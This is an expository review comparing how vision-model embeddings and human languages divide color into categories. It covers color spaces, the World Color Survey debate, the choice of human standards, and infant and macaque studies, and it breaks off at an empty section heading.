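# Comparing how vision models and human languages divide up perceptual categories

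## Perceptual categories, color charts and vision models

A perceptual category is a set of stimuli that people treat as the same kind although they vary continuously. English speakers, for example, use "green" for colors that range continuously from nearly yellow to nearly blue. Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues (2011), in *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, describe perceived color as a continuous space that each language divides into a modest number of categories. Vision models, the neural networks that turn images into internal numerical descriptions, also learn to treat some colors alike and others as different. Researchers compare the models' divisions with those of human languages to find out whether a model that handles colors well also groups them as people do.

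Two people can disagree about what to call a color without either being wrong. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Hierarchy of Color Categorization*, showed 17 students in Beijing eleven equally light colors running from green to blue, twelve times each, and had them answer "green" or "blue" each time. On a hue circle of 360 degrees, the point where answers changed from mostly green to mostly blue lay at 189.5° for one student and at 214.6° for another. The first student would therefore usually call a color at 200° blue and the second would usually call it green, though both have normal color vision.

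Suppose a vision model receives a picture of that chip. It could agree with the student who says "blue" in three ways. It could output the word "blue", group the chip with clear blues, or have an internal description of the chip that is closer to its description of a typical blue than to that of a typical green. These tests can give different results for the same model and chip.

### Boundaries, best examples and basic terms

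A category boundary is the place in a continuous range where one category gives way to the next. In practice it is a statistical estimate. Sun and colleagues fitted each student's answers with an S-shaped curve,

p("blue") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − α)/β)),

where x is the hue, β sets how gradually the answers change, and α is the hue at which the student answers "blue" half the time. That α is the boundary.

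The estimated boundary between two color categories depends partly on which colors the experimenter shows. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, had twenty people strike approaching cubes with a blue or a green saber, whichever better matched the cube's stripe. When the experimenters shifted the range of stripe colors toward one end, the boundary moved part of the way with it. A boundary measured with one set of colors may not hold exactly for another, so anyone comparing a model with people has to show both the same range.

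A focal color is the color that speakers pick as the best example of a color word. Focal colors vary less across languages than category boundaries do, though individuals still differ in which ones they choose. *NICE*, a computational account of color naming, notes that speakers of different languages sometimes choose more similar focal colors than two speakers of the same language do.

A basic color term is a single, widely shared color word that isn't restricted to one kind of object, so "red" qualifies but "blond" does not. English has eleven (black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray). In their review *Color Perception*, Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) count five in Himba, twelve in Russian and fifteen in Korean. Speakers who share the same terms can still apply them differently. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception*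 cites a study in which American English speakers were limited to the eleven terms, and all of them gave the same name to only 31% of 330 samples. Speakers of Tsimane', an Amazonian language, tend to use one term for all of green and blue, according to *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals*. For those who do, a sample between green and blue is not a borderline case.

Categories may also affect how well people tell colors apart. Take four chips in a row, A, B, C and D, with equal steps between them and a category boundary between B and C. Categorical perception is the tendency to tell B from C faster and more accurately than A from B or C from D. Testing for it, in a person or a model, depends on measuring the steps correctly, which has been a problem at the blue-green boundary in particular. Aizenman and colleagues note that this boundary falls where the signals from the eye's color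 receptors already make people unusually sensitive to small changes of hue. When experimenters space the chips so that neighbors are equally easy to distinguish, the category effect there often disappears. The size of the steps also matters. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reviews earlier work that found no effect for barely visible differences, and other work that found one for larger differences.

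### Charts and color spaces

Most naming studies use physical chips from the system that the painter Albert H. Munsell devised in 1905. The system orders colors by hue, lightness (which Munsell called value) and vividness (chroma). The Munsell chart has 330 chips, of which 320 form a grid of 40 equally spaced hues at eight levels of lightness. The other ten are neutral, ranging from white through gray to black. The World Color Survey, a database of color naming in 110 unwritten languages, is based on this chart, as are many of the tests on models.

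The grid leaves out chroma as a separate dimension. Each colored chip has the highest chroma available at its hue and lightness, and that maximum varies across the grid. Witzel and Gegenfurtner observe that the best examples of color words lie close to the chart's peaks of chroma, and they call this a peculiarity of the chip set rather than a feature of human vision. A model that responded only to chroma might therefore pick some of the same chips as people.

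Vision models take pixels as input rather than color chips. A pixel is usually three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). All possible pixels, plotted on three axes, fill a cube. HSV rewrites the same numbers as hue (an angle around a circle), saturation and value (brightness). *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) drew its test colors from the HSV hue circle because the most vivid HSV colors run along edges of the RGB cube. The network had learned from RGB images, so this choice distorted its input least.

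Neither RGB nor HSV matches how people perceive color. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022), a technical standard for web pages, illustrates the problem with HSL, a close relative of HSV that has the same hue angle. Pure blue and pure yellow both have an HSL lightness of 50%, yet yellow looks far lighter. Equal steps in hue can also look unequal. Moving 30° from 220° to 250° changes one blue to a fairly similar one, while moving 30° from 50° to 80° changes a golden yellow to a yellowish green. Both steps cover the same distance through the RGB cube.

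CIELAB is an attempt at a space in which distance does match the difference people see. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for measuring light and color, introduced it in 1976. L runs from black at 0 to white at 100, a from green to a purplish red, and b from blue to yellow. The difference between two colors is the ordinary straight-line distance,

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²).

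Hue is the angle around the L axis, and chroma is the distance from it. The chip the two students disagreed about has a lightness of 70, a chroma of 29 and a hue of 200°, so its coordinates are about (70, −27, −10). The next color in the series differs by 10° in hue and is about 5 units away.

Equal distances in CIELAB only roughly match equal perceived differences. W3C notes that a saturated blue turns visibly purple as it loses chroma at constant CIELAB hue, and the space also exaggerates chroma differences among very vivid colors. CIEDE2000 is a refined distance formula for the same coordinates, so it does not remove the blue's shift toward purple. CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2022) says the formula is meant to correlate better with the perceived size of differences. The previous edition, CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014), lists corrections for lightness, chroma, hue, and the interaction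 of chroma with hue. W3C's *Better than Lab?*, a talk on color spaces, treats a CIEDE2000 difference under 2 as barely visible.

Applied to W3C's two pairs of colors, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Blue to similar blue (220° to 250°) | Yellow to yellowish green (50° to 80°) |
|---|---|---|
| HSV or HSL hue | 30° | 30° |
| Distance in RGB | 95 | 95 |
| CIELAB hue | 11.5° | 31.8° |
| Distance in CIELAB | 41 | 52 |
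| CIEDE2000 | 15 | 25 |

If an experimenter spaced a model's test colors evenly in RGB, the visible steps between them would be small among the blues and large among the yellows, so the measured width of a category would depend partly on the scale as well as on how the model groups colors.

### What a vision model does with a color

A trained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents the image. To get the embedding of a color, an experimenter fills an image with that color, runs it through the network without changing the weights, and records the numbers at a chosen layer, usually the last. The experimenter then compares two colors by measuring the distance between their embeddings. A common measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. It is 0 when they point in the same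 direction and grows as the angle widens.

The photographs these networks trained on contain nothing like a plain field of color. For *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) therefore rendered each of the 330 Munsell chips twice, as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. They ran both versions through eleven models that together cover the four kinds of training that recur in this research.

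Some networks learn from object labels. Given a photograph, they must choose the right label from a fixed list, such as the thousand classes of ImageNet. The list need not include color words, but color can still help, for instance, to tell a lemon from a lime.

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from image-text pairs. Training moves the embedding of each picture closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. People write the captions and mention colors in them, so the models can learn human color categories directly from the text. If such a model divides colors the way English speakers do, the match may come more from the English in its captions than from the visual content of the images.

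The remaining two kinds use images alone. In self-distillation, the method behind DINOv2, two versions of a network receive different views of one picture, and one version learns to reproduce the other's output. In reconstruction, the method behind masked autoencoders (MAE), most of a picture is hidden and the network learns to fill in the missing pixels. Igali and Shamoi suggest that reconstruction preserves color well because the network has to rebuild it. They offer this only as an interpretation, since their models also differ in size, training data and other settings, any of which could cause differences that seem to come from the training method.

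### Names, boundaries and similarities

With a chart, a color space and an embedding in hand, an experimenter can compare a model with people on three different things.

Only a model that handles text can name colors. The main example is a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text and can match images to words or describe them. Results depend heavily on which colors are tested. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 94 to 98% agreement with human naming on 111 vivid, typical chips, and 70 to 83% on the full chart of 330. The full chart was compared with computational models of color naming rather than with people's own answers, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the harder colors. Still, as one would expect, the drop occurred among the colors on which people also agree least.

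A category boundary is where a system starts treating colors differently, and it can be found without using color words. De Vries and colleagues took a network trained on object labels, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to sort a few narrow bands of hue. Then they ran the whole hue circle through the network and noted where the sorting switched from one band to the next. How people name colors can also differ from how they sort them. The same paper cites a patient who had trouble naming colors but could still categorize them. The two students in Beijing used the same two color words but placed the boundary between those colors 25° apart.

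Similarities are the graded differences between all pairs of colors, and they can be represented without categories. Distances in CIELAB, for example, approximate human judgments fairly well, but CIELAB contains no category boundaries. A model whose embeddings only reproduced CIELAB would therefore score well on similarity without having any color categories.

Conversely, models can score about the same on color categories but differ widely on color similarity. Igali and Shamoi compared eleven models with COLIBRI, a description of 86 overlapping color categories fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, in which one color can be partly red and partly dark red. When they grouped the models' embeddings into clusters and compared these with the human categories, all eleven models scored between 0.27 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. When they compared graded similarities instead,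 and removed the part that CIEDE2000 distance could account for, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.47.

People's answers also depend on the task. *Perceptual and categorical judgements of colour similarity* found that both Westerners and Himba speakers tended to ignore category boundaries when matching colors to samples, and split the range into two equal halves. In a visual search task, their responses largely followed the boundaries. If a comparison takes its human data from matching and its model data from something closer to search, it could find a mismatch caused entirely by the difference in tasks.

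### Why the comparison matters, and how it proceeds

In named-concept oversight, people check or steer a model through internal variables that carry human labels. Suppose an engineer finds a variable that is high for grass, limes and emeralds, and labels it "green". The label will be right for every typical green but may be wrong for the chip at 200°, or for a whole band of colors around it. An inspector relying on the label would then misjudge what the model is responding to, and ordinary examples would not reveal the error, because human and model categories are most likely to match on those. Color is convenient for studying this problem because experimenters can vary it in small, measured steps and compare models with naming data from many languages. Findings about color may not carry over to less well-defined concepts.

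A comparison goes through these steps, in this order:

1. Choose the human standard. This means deciding whose categories count, in which language, and whether the target is names, boundaries or similarities.
2. Choose the colors and render them as images. The color space fixes what "evenly spaced" means, and people and model should get the same range.
3. Choose a readout, the procedure that turns embeddings or answers into categories. Clustering the embeddings is one; training a new last layer is another.
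4. Score the agreement. The natural ceiling is how well people agree with one another, which for color names is well short of perfect.
5. Test simpler explanations of a match. Igali and Shamoi's correction for CIEDE2000 distance belongs here, and so does a check that brightness or the uneven chroma of the Munsell chart is not doing the work.

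## How languages divide color, and which standard to choose

Before testing a model, an experimenter has to decide which language's color categories it should match. The choice matters only if languages divide color differently, and linguists and anthropologists have argued since 1969 about how much they do. Researchers now compare vision models with the naming data from that debate.

This line of research began with *Basic Color Terms*, by the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay. After studying 20 languages, they proposed that there are exactly eleven basic color categories, the ones English has basic terms for, and that the basic terms of every language name categories from this set. Kay and Cook describe the method in *World Color Survey*. Berlin and Kay first asked a speaker, with no colors in view, for the smallest set of simple words that could name any color. They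 then laid a clear sheet over a Munsell chart and had the speaker mark, for each word, every chip it could name and its best examples.

Berlin and Kay also proposed that languages acquire basic color terms in a partly fixed order, which *Yélî Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* sets out in a table. A language with only two terms has white and black. Red is added third, followed by green and yellow in either order, then blue and brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and gray. A language with a word for blue should therefore also have one for red. In the later versions, as Kay and Cook describe them, the early terms are much broader than the English words suggest. A two-term language has one word for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue, and new terms split these groups. The 2009 revision allows several routes from two terms to six.

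Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, list critics' main objections to Berlin and Kay's evidence. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, and most were represented by a single speaker. All the speakers lived or were at least tested in the San Francisco area, and all also knew English. Berlin and Kay used no statistical test. They judged by eye that terms from different languages fell in the same parts of the chart, and people sometimes see clusters in randomly scattered points. The critic John Lucy added that the method was bound to find universals because the investigator decided which "color" each foreign term counted as.

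Kay and colleagues began the World Color Survey in 1976 to meet these objections. Linguist-missionaries from SIL International collected data in the field from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in 45 families. They tested an average of 24 speakers per language, though as few as six for some, and looked for monolingual speakers. Each speaker saw the 330 chips one at a time, in a fixed shuffled order, and gave a short name for each. The fieldworker used the answers to identify the basic terms, then showed the speaker the whole chart and asked for the best example or examples of each term. The survey therefore recorded each category's extent separately from its best examples.

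*Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework* (2020) criticizes the survey for its complex instructions and for using chips that mix differences in hue and saturation, both of which probably affected the choice of best examples.

### Testing whether color terms cluster

Kay and Regier used the survey to run the statistical test that the debate had lacked. Their Monte Carlo test compared the real data with many randomized versions of the same data.

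1. They reduced each term in each language to one point. For each speaker, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of all the chips that the speaker had given that name. They then averaged over speakers and moved the result to the most similar chip on the chart. This point is the term's centroid.
2. For each term c in a language l, they found the nearest term c* in every other language l*, and added up all these distances:

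   D = Σ(l, l*) Σ(c in l) min(c* in l*) distance(c, c*).

A low D means that terms from different languages lie close together.
3. They picked a random angle for each language and rotated all of its centroids around the lightness axis by that angle. This preserved the number of terms in each language and roughly the spacing between them, but the terms no longer lined up with those of other languages.
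4. They repeated the rotation 1,000 times and calculated D each time.

The real D was lower than all 1,000 randomized values (P < 0.001). The randomized sets were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real one, according to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2015). That ratio probably understates how tightly the terms for chromatic colors cluster, because rotating a language hardly moves its words for black and white, which lie near the axis of rotation.

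A second test of the same kind compared the survey with Berlin and Kay's original 20 languages. The real distances were again smaller than in any of the 1,000 rotated versions, and the result held after Kay and Regier removed the three unwritten languages from the older sample. On average, 153 centroids of individual survey speakers fell on each chip at the center of one of the eleven English terms, compared with 61 on each of the other chips. Industrialization therefore can't explain all of the similarity.

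Centroids give little information about boundaries, since a wide category and a narrow one can share a center. In 2006, Angela Brown and Delwin Lindsey compared whole categories instead. According to Xiao and colleagues, the pair recorded which of the 320 colored chips each speaker's term covered, then had an algorithm sort all the terms into a set number of groups. Two groups corresponded roughly to "warm" and "cool" colors, and when there were three to ten groups, none crossed the warm-cool border. In Kay and Cook's summary of the wider result, the survey's languages often have fewer boundaries than English but tend to put them in the same places.

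### Best examples

In the universalist view, languages build their color categories around a few focal colors. In the relativist view, each language sets its category boundaries by convention, and the best example of a category is its centroid, or middle. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, reasoned that if the relativists were right, best examples should vary across languages as much as centroids do.

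They first counted how often speakers in the survey chose each chip as a best example of any term. The lightest chip got 2,048 choices and the darkest 1,988. Among the colored chips, choices peaked at yellow (752), red (668), green (351) and blue (253), at or near one American speaker's best examples of the English words. Next they measured how far each survey language lay from Berlin and Kay's languages, once by category centers (centroids) and once by best examples. The summed distance averaged 6,392 for centroids and 5,597 for best examples, about 12% less. So best examples agree somewhat better across languages than centroids do.

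Regier and colleagues also tried to predict boundaries from best examples. They placed a bell-shaped distribution at each best example in CIELAB, fitted its width to the data, and gave every chip the name of whichever distribution was highest there. They tested this on Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea that relativists had offered as a counterexample. The procedure named 90% of the chips correctly when it started from the best examples Berinmo speakers chose, and 84% when it started from the survey's peaks, each about one chip away. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure had five adjustable widths and half of the Berinmo chart was filled in by copying the neighboring column. It still suggests that languages with nearly the same focal colors can have visibly different boundaries.

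### Berinmo, Himba and Hadza

Berinmo has five basic color terms. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes one that covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another, with no English equivalent, that covers parts of green, yellow and orange.

The differences show up in memory and perception as well as in naming. In *Color categories are not universal*, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) tried to repeat, with Berinmo speakers, experiments in which speakers of Dani, another language with few color terms, had remembered focal colors better than others. Berinmo speakers showed no such advantage once the researchers corrected for their tendency to favor certain answers. Both English and Berinmo speakers showed categorical perception, but only at the color boundaries of their own language. Roberson and colleagues later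 found a similar pattern of memory among the Himba of Namibia, who remembered good examples of their own categories better than poor ones, whether or not the colors were good examples in English.

Regier and colleagues replied that Berinmo is not so unusual. Yaminahua, spoken in Peru, divides the chart in much the same way, as do a few other languages in the survey. That weakens the case that languages draw boundaries arbitrarily, but not the finding that English and Berinmo speakers differ in which colors they confuse. Researchers have studied infants and monkeys to learn whether any categories exist before language.

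The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, do not clearly share a single system for naming colors. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) report that the average speaker named only about half of 23 color tiles. "Don't know" was the most common response, yet each tile still received about eight different names. When a speaker did use one word for several tiles, those tiles fell entirely inside one of the categories common in the World Color Survey 74% of the time. Speakers differed in which of these categories they had, and none had all of them.

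A small grouping fits inside a large category fairly easily, so the 74% should be compared with a baseline. Lindsey and colleagues used rotation, as Kay and Regier had, and found the best match near the hues' real position. Christoph Witzel objected that the results could reflect how saturated the tiles were. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that more people named the more saturated tiles (r = 0.72) and that people agreed more about those tiles' names (r = 0.74), but answered that saturation doesn't predict which tiles are given the same name.

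Speakers of a language with more settled color terms can also follow different systems. In *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, Lindsey and Brown (2009) sorted 2,367 of the survey's speakers by how they divided the color chart, regardless of language. The speakers fell into three to six groups, each with its own naming system, or "motif," drawn from the same eleven categories. The motifs recur in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages contain several of them.

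### Where the two sides agree

Kay and Regier accept that languages differ considerably in how many major color terms they have, and can differ significantly in where the boundaries lie. They claim a statistical tendency across languages rather than a rule for each one. Roberson and colleagues accept at least one constraint, that a word covering two colors also covers the colors between them. Kay and Cook, who write as universalists, report that Berinmo and the other supposed counterexamples fit the general pattern on closer analysis, but that a few other languages, which no critic had mentioned, do not.

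Abbott, Griffiths and Regier (2016), in *Focal colors across languages are representative members of color categories*, combine the two positions. They take from the relativists the idea that best examples depend on categories, and from the universalists the idea that categories vary within limits, which they attribute to the need to communicate efficiently about color. In their model, the best example of a term is the chip that gives the strongest evidence for that term over the speaker's other terms:

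R(x, t) = log [ p(x | t) / Σ(t′ ≠ t) p(x | t′) p(t′) ].

Here p(x | t) is high when chip x lies well inside category t, and the sum in the denominator is high when x also fits other categories. The prior p(t′) gives more weight to terms that cover more chips. So a good example of "green" is a chip that is typical of green and unlikely to be called blue or yellow.

For every speaker and term, Abbott and colleagues ranked all 330 chips by this score. The chip the speaker had chosen ranked 28th on average, compared with 39th under the next best rule and 79th under a rule that favored the most vivid chip in the category. Vividness alone therefore explains best examples poorly, even on a chart whose chroma is uneven. Every chip was at least one speaker's best example of some term. The decisive cases were categories with unusual shapes, where a fixed set of focal colors and the representativeness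 score predict different choices. In these cases, the best examples tended to move with the category.

When a model is tested, a match on focal colors may therefore not be separate evidence from a match on categories. A network that groups colors roughly as English does could have similar best examples just because of that grouping, without any special response to pure red or pure green. It is also risky to infer matching categories from matching focal colors, because languages with similar focal colors can have very different category boundaries.

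### Five standards for a model

Suppose 25 English speakers name the color of a chip between green and blue, and 14 say "green" while 11 say "blue". An experimenter could use these answers in several ways.

| Human standard | What it contains for this chip | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Majority names in one language | "Green" | The model groups the chip with the greens |
| Consensus chips of English speakers | Nothing, because speakers disagree | The chip is not in the test |
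| Spread over individual speakers | 56% "green", 44% "blue" | The model's boundary falls where speakers' boundaries fall |
| The whole World Color Survey | An answer for each language, often one word for both green and blue | The model's grouping resembles those found across languages |
| Graded membership | A degree of green and a degree of blue | The model's degrees are similar |

**Majority names** are the easiest to use because they give each chip one correct answer. But they treat a vote of 14 to 11 like a vote of 25 to 0, so a model is penalized as much for choosing the name 11 speakers used as for choosing a name nobody used. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* (Joe and Gooyabadi, 2021) supplements majority maps with heatmaps that show each chip's probability of lying on a boundary. Two groups of speakers can have almost the same majority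 map but very different heatmaps. If a language contains several motifs, taking the majority name for each chip can also produce a map that no speaker uses.

Synonyms can distort a vote too. *Basic color categories and Mandarin Chinese color terms* found that most color categories in Mandarin have several words that cover virtually the same range on the chart. Suppose 15 of 25 speakers call a chip red but split evenly among three words for red, while the other ten all use one word for pink. The most common word is then the one for pink, even though most speakers called the chip red. The experimenter has to merge synonyms before counting the votes.

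The permitted vocabulary also affects the result. In Lindsey and Brown's *The color lexicon of American English* (2014), 51 Americans who named the 330 chips freely used 122 different single-word terms. Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Colour in Translation*, collected free names for 600 colors and estimated how many names each language needs to cover the full range: 47 for American English, 32 for British English, 32 for Greek, 27 for French and 7 for Himba. A model that separates turquoise from both blue and green would look wrong against the eleven basic terms but not against the longer list. The number of terms also depends heavily on the counting rule. Himba has seven names by this estimate, but other researchers count five basic terms. Abbott and colleagues count a term as major if it is the most common name for at least ten chips, while *Symmetry in category systems across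 languages* counts any term that at least 60% of speakers used for the same chip.

A model that perfectly copied how one group of English speakers names colors would still not perfectly match another group. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compared its own English naming data with Lindsey and Brown's. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance agreement between two groupings and 1 is a perfect match, the two sets scored 0.73 when speakers chose from a fixed list and 0.75 when they named freely. A model that scored 0.75 against one group's data would match that group about as well as another group of people does.

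**Consensus chips** avoid disagreement by leaving out every chip on which people differ. But people differ mostly near boundaries, so this removes the chips that would show where the model's boundaries are. For example, the two students in Beijing had boundaries between green and blue at 189.5° and 214.6°, on a series of colors 10° apart. Their most common answers would differ for the chips at 190°, 200° and 210°. Without those three, the nearest remaining chips are at 180° and 220°, and a model could put its boundary anywhere in that 40° gap and still score 100%.

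The gap usually grows with more speakers, because each new speaker can only add disagreements. Xiao and colleagues report that, in Brown and Lindsey's analysis, speakers of the same language agreed least around the warm-cool border, and that this division remained no matter how many groups Brown and Lindsey specified. A test limited to chips that speakers agree on would therefore tend to drop the colors around one of the most widespread divisions in human color naming. The agreed chips are still useful for checking that a readout works at all, since there is no point in asking where a model divides green from blue if it can't separate a clear green from a clear blue.

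Agreement also depends on how vivid the colors are. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) had 92 people name 18 patches of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. The names matched the intended hue 74% of the time for highly saturated patches and 25% for weakly saturated ones. Some mismatches were only more specific names, such as "lime" for a green, but people also called many of the dull yellows brown, gray or beige. The Munsell chart shows each hue and lightness at its most vivid, so even the full set of 330 chips leaves out many of the dull colors that people disagree on, which are common in photographs.

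Using **the spread over individual speakers** as the standard preserves their disagreement. The experimenter checks whether the model's boundary lies within the range of human boundaries, and how far it is from the middle, rather than whether the model gives the right answer for a chip. Joe and Gooyabadi offer a way to do this without translating any words. For each pair of neighboring chips, they record a 1 if a speaker gave both the same name and a 0 if not. An experimenter could record a model's categories in the same form and compare them with each speaker's.

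Each speaker in the survey named each chip only once, so a 56% share for "green" could come from people who disagree firmly or from people who all hesitate. The Beijing experiment showed every color twelve times, so its data can distinguish these cases. The survey's samples are also small. With 24 speakers, the standard error on an even split is about ten percentage points.

Comparing a model with **the whole survey** avoids treating English as the human norm. *Green and Blue*, a chapter of an online atlas of language structures, reports that over half of the survey's languages have a single term for green and blue. A model that never separates the two would differ from English but match most of the surveyed languages on this point. However, pooling the languages produces an average that matches none of them. Kay and Regier's map of pooled centroids has a peak between English green and English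 blue, probably because so many languages have one term for both. A model with a separate blue-green category there, alongside green and blue, would fit the pooled map without resembling any of the languages that produced the peak.

Comparing the model with each language separately avoids this, but with 110 languages to choose from, one is likely to fit fairly well by luck. Kay and Regier's rotation provides a baseline here too, by showing how good the best match usually is when the model's categories are turned by random angles. The survey also has an advantage for models trained on captions. Its languages were unwritten, so a model can have learned little about their categories directly from captions. For the same reason, the survey provides little evidence about the languages in which most people use these models. The data are also about fifty years old, and naming systems change. *The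 evolution of GRUE* reports a new color term emerging among the Himba, whose language is well known for having one word for green and blue.

Under **graded membership**, a chip can be green to any degree. *Why GRUE?* traces the approach to a 1978 paper by Kay and Chad McDaniel, who treated color categories as fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. In their scheme, orange is the overlap of red and yellow, and a term for green and blue is the union of the two. COLIBRI, which Igali and Shamoi used, is a recent standard of this kind. Graded standards suit models well because distances between embeddings are graded too. But they have no boundaries until someone picks a cutoff, and a membership of 0.5 could mean either that speakers were divided or that each found the color half green.

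The right standard depends on the claim. If engineers want to know whether a variable labeled "green" will mislead English-speaking inspectors, they need the spread of English speakers' answers, including those for dull colors and colors between categories. If researchers claim that a network developed human color categories without learning them from text, they should compare it with each language in the survey, not just one. Majority names are enough for a first score if the experimenter also reports how the model did at each level of human agreement. This breakdown distinguishes a model that fails only on colors people disagree about from one that fails on clear greens.

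## Separating seeing from naming in people and animals

Researchers can't tell from naming data whether a boundary between categories lies in perception or in vocabulary. English speakers who call one color chip green and the next one blue would give the same answers whether the two chips look especially different to them or they have only learned to change words at that point. This problem remains even when a boundary recurs in unrelated languages, because people with similar needs could settle on similar words. To separate perception from vocabulary, researchers have tested infants, animals, a man who lost his color words, and speakers whose languages put boundaries in different places.

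If the eyes and brain create the boundaries, infants should have them before they can talk, monkeys with nearly the same color vision as humans should share them, and people who lose their color words should keep the boundaries. A network trained without words would have them only if it happened to learn similar processing. If vocabulary creates the boundaries, infants and monkeys should have no shared categories, and a network trained without words should match human languages no better than chance. Boundaries may also follow useful distinctions, such as ripe versus unripe fruit, and an animal or network that needed the same distinctions could develop the boundaries without words. So a match in a wordless network would count against vocabulary as the only source, but it wouldn't show that people acquired their boundaries the same way.

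People might need words to learn a category but not to use it afterwards, or they might draw on words each time they judge a color. Studies of infants and animals help test whether learning a category requires words, while studies of people with brain damage and experiments that keep people's verbal memory busy help test whether using one does.

### Infants of four to six months

Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested whether infants group colors before they can talk. They took 14 hues at regular steps around the Munsell hue circle, all equally light and close to the most vivid available, and tested 13 pairs of neighbors. Each infant was tested on one pair. The infant first saw two identical squares of one hue for eight trials, then a square of that hue beside a square of the new one (Skelton and Franklin, 2019, *Infants look longer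 at colours that adults like*). Infants usually look longer at something new, so a longer look at the new hue suggested that the infant treated it as a different kind of color. The researchers added infants to each pair until the statistics clearly favored one answer, and ended with 179 in total, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*.

The infants' responses divided the circle into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These divisions resembled common ones in the World Color Survey. *Categorical Perception in Infancy*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a further finding that distances in CIELAB did not predict which pairs made infants look longer at the new hue. This counts against the idea that the infants merely noticed larger differences, although CIELAB describes adult vision and may fit infants poorly.

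The infants' boundaries also lined up with two signals that the eye sends to the brain. One compares the responses of the long- and medium-wavelength cones, and the other compares the response of the short-wavelength cones with both. Skelton and colleagues conclude that biology partly determines color categories. A network that takes in RGB pixels has no such signals built in, though it may learn something like them.

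There are several reasons for caution. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, point out that infants several months old have already had considerable exposure to their culture. The infants in the 2017 study all came from one culture. The colors they saw all had the same lightness, so the experiment couldn't test pink or brown, which differ from red and orange largely in lightness. Infants also prefer some colors to others. When Skelton and Franklin reanalyzed the first trial, before any hue was familiar, they found that infants had looked at a greenish blue for 4.2 seconds on average and at a dark yellow for only 2.0. Such a preference could be mistaken for a response to novelty, though the risk is smaller when the two hues are neighbors. Franklin, in *The case for infant colour categories*, calls the existence of such categories controversial despite four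 decades of evidence.

Brain measurements support at least the green-blue boundary. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) showed infants of five to seven months a color that alternated either between green and blue or between two greens. The colors in each pair were equally far apart in CIELAB color space. Only the green-blue alternation raised blood oxygen in areas toward the side and back of the brain, and it did so in both hemispheres.

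### Macaques

Macaques have nearly the same color vision as people but no words. Garside and colleagues trained four of them to look at a colored disc, remember it for under a second, and then pick the same color from four options. The 64 colors were evenly spaced around a hue circle in CIELUV, a color space related to CIELAB. The animals completed 209,456 trials. They got a reward only for an exact match, so the researchers never taught them any categories.

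The monkeys' mistakes were useful because an animal with a category for green should tend to err toward the middle of green. At first the four monkeys seemed to share two categories, one centered on peach and one on teal, but uneven spacing of the colors can produce the same pattern of mistakes. If the test colors near teal are harder to tell apart than those elsewhere, an animal will err toward teal more often because it has more similar options there.

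The two explanations predict different mistakes between neighboring colors. Suppose one color lies at the center of a category and another just beside it. If the category is real, the animal will mistake the outer color for the central one more often than the reverse, whereas if the spacing is uneven, both mistakes will be equally common. Garside and colleagues fitted a model of each explanation, with the same number of adjustable values, and compared them on AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The uneven-spacing model scored 196,792 and the category model scored 198,005. The researchers concluded that the monkeys had no shared color categories.

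One monkey did seem to have a color category of its own, centered on pea green, where its mistakes showed the expected asymmetry. Garside and colleagues take this as evidence that monkeys can form color categories and that their method can detect them. The evidence is thin because uneven spacing still explained this monkey's data as a whole better than categories did. The monkey also had a small lesion in its visual cortex, although the researchers kept the colors out of the affected part of its view.

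When the team applied the same models to an existing set of human data, categories fitted better than uneven spacing (74,864 against 75,585, where lower is better). English speakers' mistakes in three datasets pointed to four or five shared categories, with the main four at pink, orange, green and blue. So the task misses several categories that English speakers certainly have, and it may have missed some in monkeys too. The 64 colors were also all equally light and equally saturated, so they included no good red or yellow. The human participants mostly chose from a continuous ring of colors without feedback, while the monkeys chose from four options and learned each time whether they were right. The team ran the four-option version on people online and found a similar pattern, but those participants got no feedback and each provided too little data for individual analysis.

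Earlier studies of primates had mixed results. One reported human-like categories in macaques, but Garside and colleagues say that its comparisons across categories were easier than its comparisons within them. Davidoff and Fagot, in *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories*, found that people but not baboons discriminated colors better across a category boundary. On balance, nearly human color vision doesn't seem to be enough to produce shared categories. This is hard to reconcile with the infant results unless infants differ from monkeys in something other than color vision, or unless looking longer at a new color measures something different from matching colors for a reward.

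### A man who lost his color words

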